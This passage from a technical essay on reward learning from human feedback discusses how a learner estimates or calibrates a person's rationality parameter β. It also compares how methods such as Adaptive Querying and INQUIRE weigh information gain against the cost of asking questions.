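Averaging over β is usually the best of the three policies when the ordinary answers can be checked against one another, for instance because several of them concern the same weights. The learner can then estimate how reliable the person is while it learns what they want. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* tested a similar approach in 2020, but the unknown was the smallest difference a person notices. The robot let 100 simulated people answer "about equal", and it learned each person's threshold and utility function together from the same answers. It learned more slowly than a robot that knew the threshold, but faster than one that forced people to choose. Averaging requires a reasonable prior on β and more computation.

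Assuming a low β needs neither. It suits a learner that has few answers, all of one type, and only needs to know which option is better. In the table, it lost less than 0.1 bits compared with averaging. It is a poor choice when the strength of a preference matters, because underestimating β exaggerates utility gaps. It is also a poor choice when the learner combines types, because using one low value for all of them can leave the trade-offs permanently wrong.

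Calibration is best when ordinary answers can't supply the missing information. In the example of the shared flat, no number of choices about room temperature shows whose preference is stronger. Knowing both people's β would settle it, though that is only about one bit of information. Calibration is also attractive when ordinary answers are scarce or dangerous to collect, as with stop signals on a real vehicle, but the person can practise easily in a simulator.

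Estimating β is most useful when one estimate serves many later tasks, so it matters how well β transfers. In the simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, β transferred between utility functions for short-sighted people but not for optimists. For people who care mainly about the best moment, β hardly varied between utility functions, however strong the bias. Yet the learner with a fitted β did worse than one with the exact model at some of the settings where β varied least.

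Transferring β also requires a common scale. In those simulations, every utility function had weights whose squares added up to one. In the user study, the "unknown" utility function was another table of points, so a β measured per point could carry over directly. Someone's own preferences about their kitchen aren't measured in points, so a learner that applies the calibrated β to them assumes that a unit of its kitchen utility function matters to the person as much as a point did.

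An estimate for one person may be far off for another. In the tilted-bar experiment that Xing reanalysed, the highest β was six times the lowest. Calibrating each person separately is wasteful if they soon leave, and *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (2011) describes the workforce on many platforms as large, anonymous and transient. The paper suggests either asking each worker a few pilot questions or judging them by how their answers compare with other people's. Results from earlier workers can still provide a prior on β for the next one, so calibration adds less information.

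β also may not transfer between types of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues point out that someone who misjudges how events will unfold gives worse demonstrations, because demonstrating requires planning, but can still compare two finished trajectories without that misjudgement affecting the answer. A β estimated from comparisons would make the learner overconfident about demonstrations, so each type needs its own calibration. At 20 answers per type, calibrating three types would take 60 answers.

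Reusing calibration questions also has limits. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) warns that control questions from a small pool recur and workers flag them. People who recognise a test question may answer it more carefully than ordinary questions, which would make the estimate of β too high.

When a learner calibrates several people or types of feedback and keeps the best one, the highest estimate is likely to be partly luck. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) simulated 31 workers who labelled 1,000 items, with ten control questions to estimate each worker's reliability. Its method for choosing workers penalises those whose reliability estimates are noisy, which worked better than using the estimates unadjusted. The same correction would make sense for a learner choosing between a well-tested type of feedback and one with a higher but less certain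 estimate of β.

### How existing methods charge for answers

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* subtracts a cost from the information. The robot looks for the question Q with the highest value of

I(θ; C) − cost(Q),

and stops when even the best question scores below zero. The proof that this is the right time to stop rests on diminishing returns. If no later answer can add more than it would add now, a series of j further questions scores at most j times the best current score, which is negative.

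That argument can fail when β is unknown, because a calibration answer has no value until the robot has received an ordinary answer. Suppose β is equally likely to be 0 or 3, and each ordinary answer carries a penalty equivalent to 0.16 bits. An ordinary answer gives 0.15 bits and a calibration answer gives none, so the robot stops at once. If it could find out β first, it would ask for an ordinary answer only when β was 3 and gain 0.72 − 0.16 = 0.56 bits, or 0.28 on average. Calibration would therefore be worthwhile at any total penalty below 0.28 bits, but under this stopping rule the robot never tries it.

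The same paper also derives a score for a robot that doesn't know β. The score averages, over the possible values of β, the information that the answer would give a robot that knew β. In the example, this average is 0.36 bits, but the robot would get only 0.15. Subtracting a penalty for asking from such a score would make the robot ask too many questions.

In simulations from 2020, the rule stopped at close to the best moment. The cost of a question was a constant, reduced if the two trajectories differed mainly in one feature, which should make them easier to compare. The researchers used 100 simulated people to set the constant so that the robot would stop once its estimate of the weights had levelled off, then tested the rule on 100 others. The experiment shows that the rule works for a given cost, but that cost did not measure anyone's time or effort.

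In their user study, fifteen people trained a robot arm in two ways, with five demonstrations and with one demonstration followed by 15 comparisons. The researchers chose these numbers so that both methods would teach a simulated learner about equally well, which matched the methods on information rather than cost. The robot took about 45 seconds to generate each comparison, so people spent about 11 minutes waiting. They preferred the robot trained with comparisons but did not rate it as significantly easier to train.

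*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* divides by cost. Each format f, such as corrections or approval, receives the score

ψ(f) / (V(f) × C(f)) + a bonus for formats it has seldom used,

where ψ(f) is the probability that the person responds and C(f) is the cost in time or effort. The robot deducts the cost of each query from a budget and stops when nothing is left. The paper calls V(f) the information gain, but it measures the difference between what the feedback has revealed and what the robot's model has learned from it. Since V(f) is in the denominator, the formula favours formats that leave little still to be learned. *Adaptive Querying* assumes that an expert supplies the costs and response probabilities, or that the robot learned them beforehand, and does not charge for learning them. It also assumes that feedback is accurate, so it has no β to estimate when it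 chooses a format.

*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) likewise lets designers set the costs of demonstrations, preferences and corrections when a robot chooses between them by information gain. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) weighs how informative each human teacher is against the cost of asking them, and includes a procedure for estimating each teacher's β. An earlier paper, *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), assumes every teacher's β is known in advance, so estimating it adds no cost.

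Measurements of the real burden are rarer. In 2026, *Asking Smarter Questions* compared workload ratings from 12 people who had answered preference questions with ratings from 12 others who had corrected a robot by moving its arm by hand. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for answering questions and 31.7 for moving the arm. Overall workload was 17.4 and 24.2, but the difference was not statistically significant. With physical demand excluded, the figures were 20.1 and 22.7. Answering questions clearly took less physical effort, but the study found no clear reduction in mental effort. The ratings cover whole sessions, so they don't show how much effort each answer took, and the robot did not use them to choose its questions.

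Of these methods, the one by Liu and colleagues most clearly accounts for the effort of estimating reliability, because control questions count toward the same limit as the questions of interest. Learning an unknown response parameter from ordinary answers, as in the "about equal" experiment, also accounts for this effort in full, since it uses no extra answers that could go uncounted. Most of the other methods count the questions asked but not the effort of getting the knowledge needed to interpret the answers.

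### Bits and minutes

Feedback types can be compared by how many bits each provides in the same number of minutes, including calibration. This comparison doesn't require a common unit for bits and minutes, the lack of which is one objection to this kind of accounting. The ranking may change if the budget is physical effort instead of minutes, in which case the choice between types depends on which resource is scarce.

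A learner needs a common unit for information and cost when it decides how large the budget should be or subtracts costs from information. This problem arises in one of the baselines in *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025), where a robot can ask for a preference, request a demonstration of a skill, or leave a task to the person. The baseline needs an extra scaling factor to weigh information against the cost of each query. Changing that factor changes when the robot asks for help, and information theory doesn't determine its value.

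Value of information avoids the conversion by using utility to measure both the benefit of feedback and the burden of giving it. *Value of Information* (2026) uses it to decide when a language model should ask a user to clarify a request. The model estimates how much a better-informed action would improve the expected result, which depends on how ambiguous the request is and how serious a mistake would be. It then weighs this gain against the user's time and effort in answering. Someone still has to decide how much utility a minute of the user's time is worth, but the user can help with this because it depends on their own interests.

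No fixed rate for converting bits to utility could serve as a substitute. Suppose asking either of the coffee robot's questions reduces utility by the same amount. Any rate high enough to justify the question about drinks, which gives 0.19 bits, would also justify the question about jazz, which gives 1 bit but has no value.
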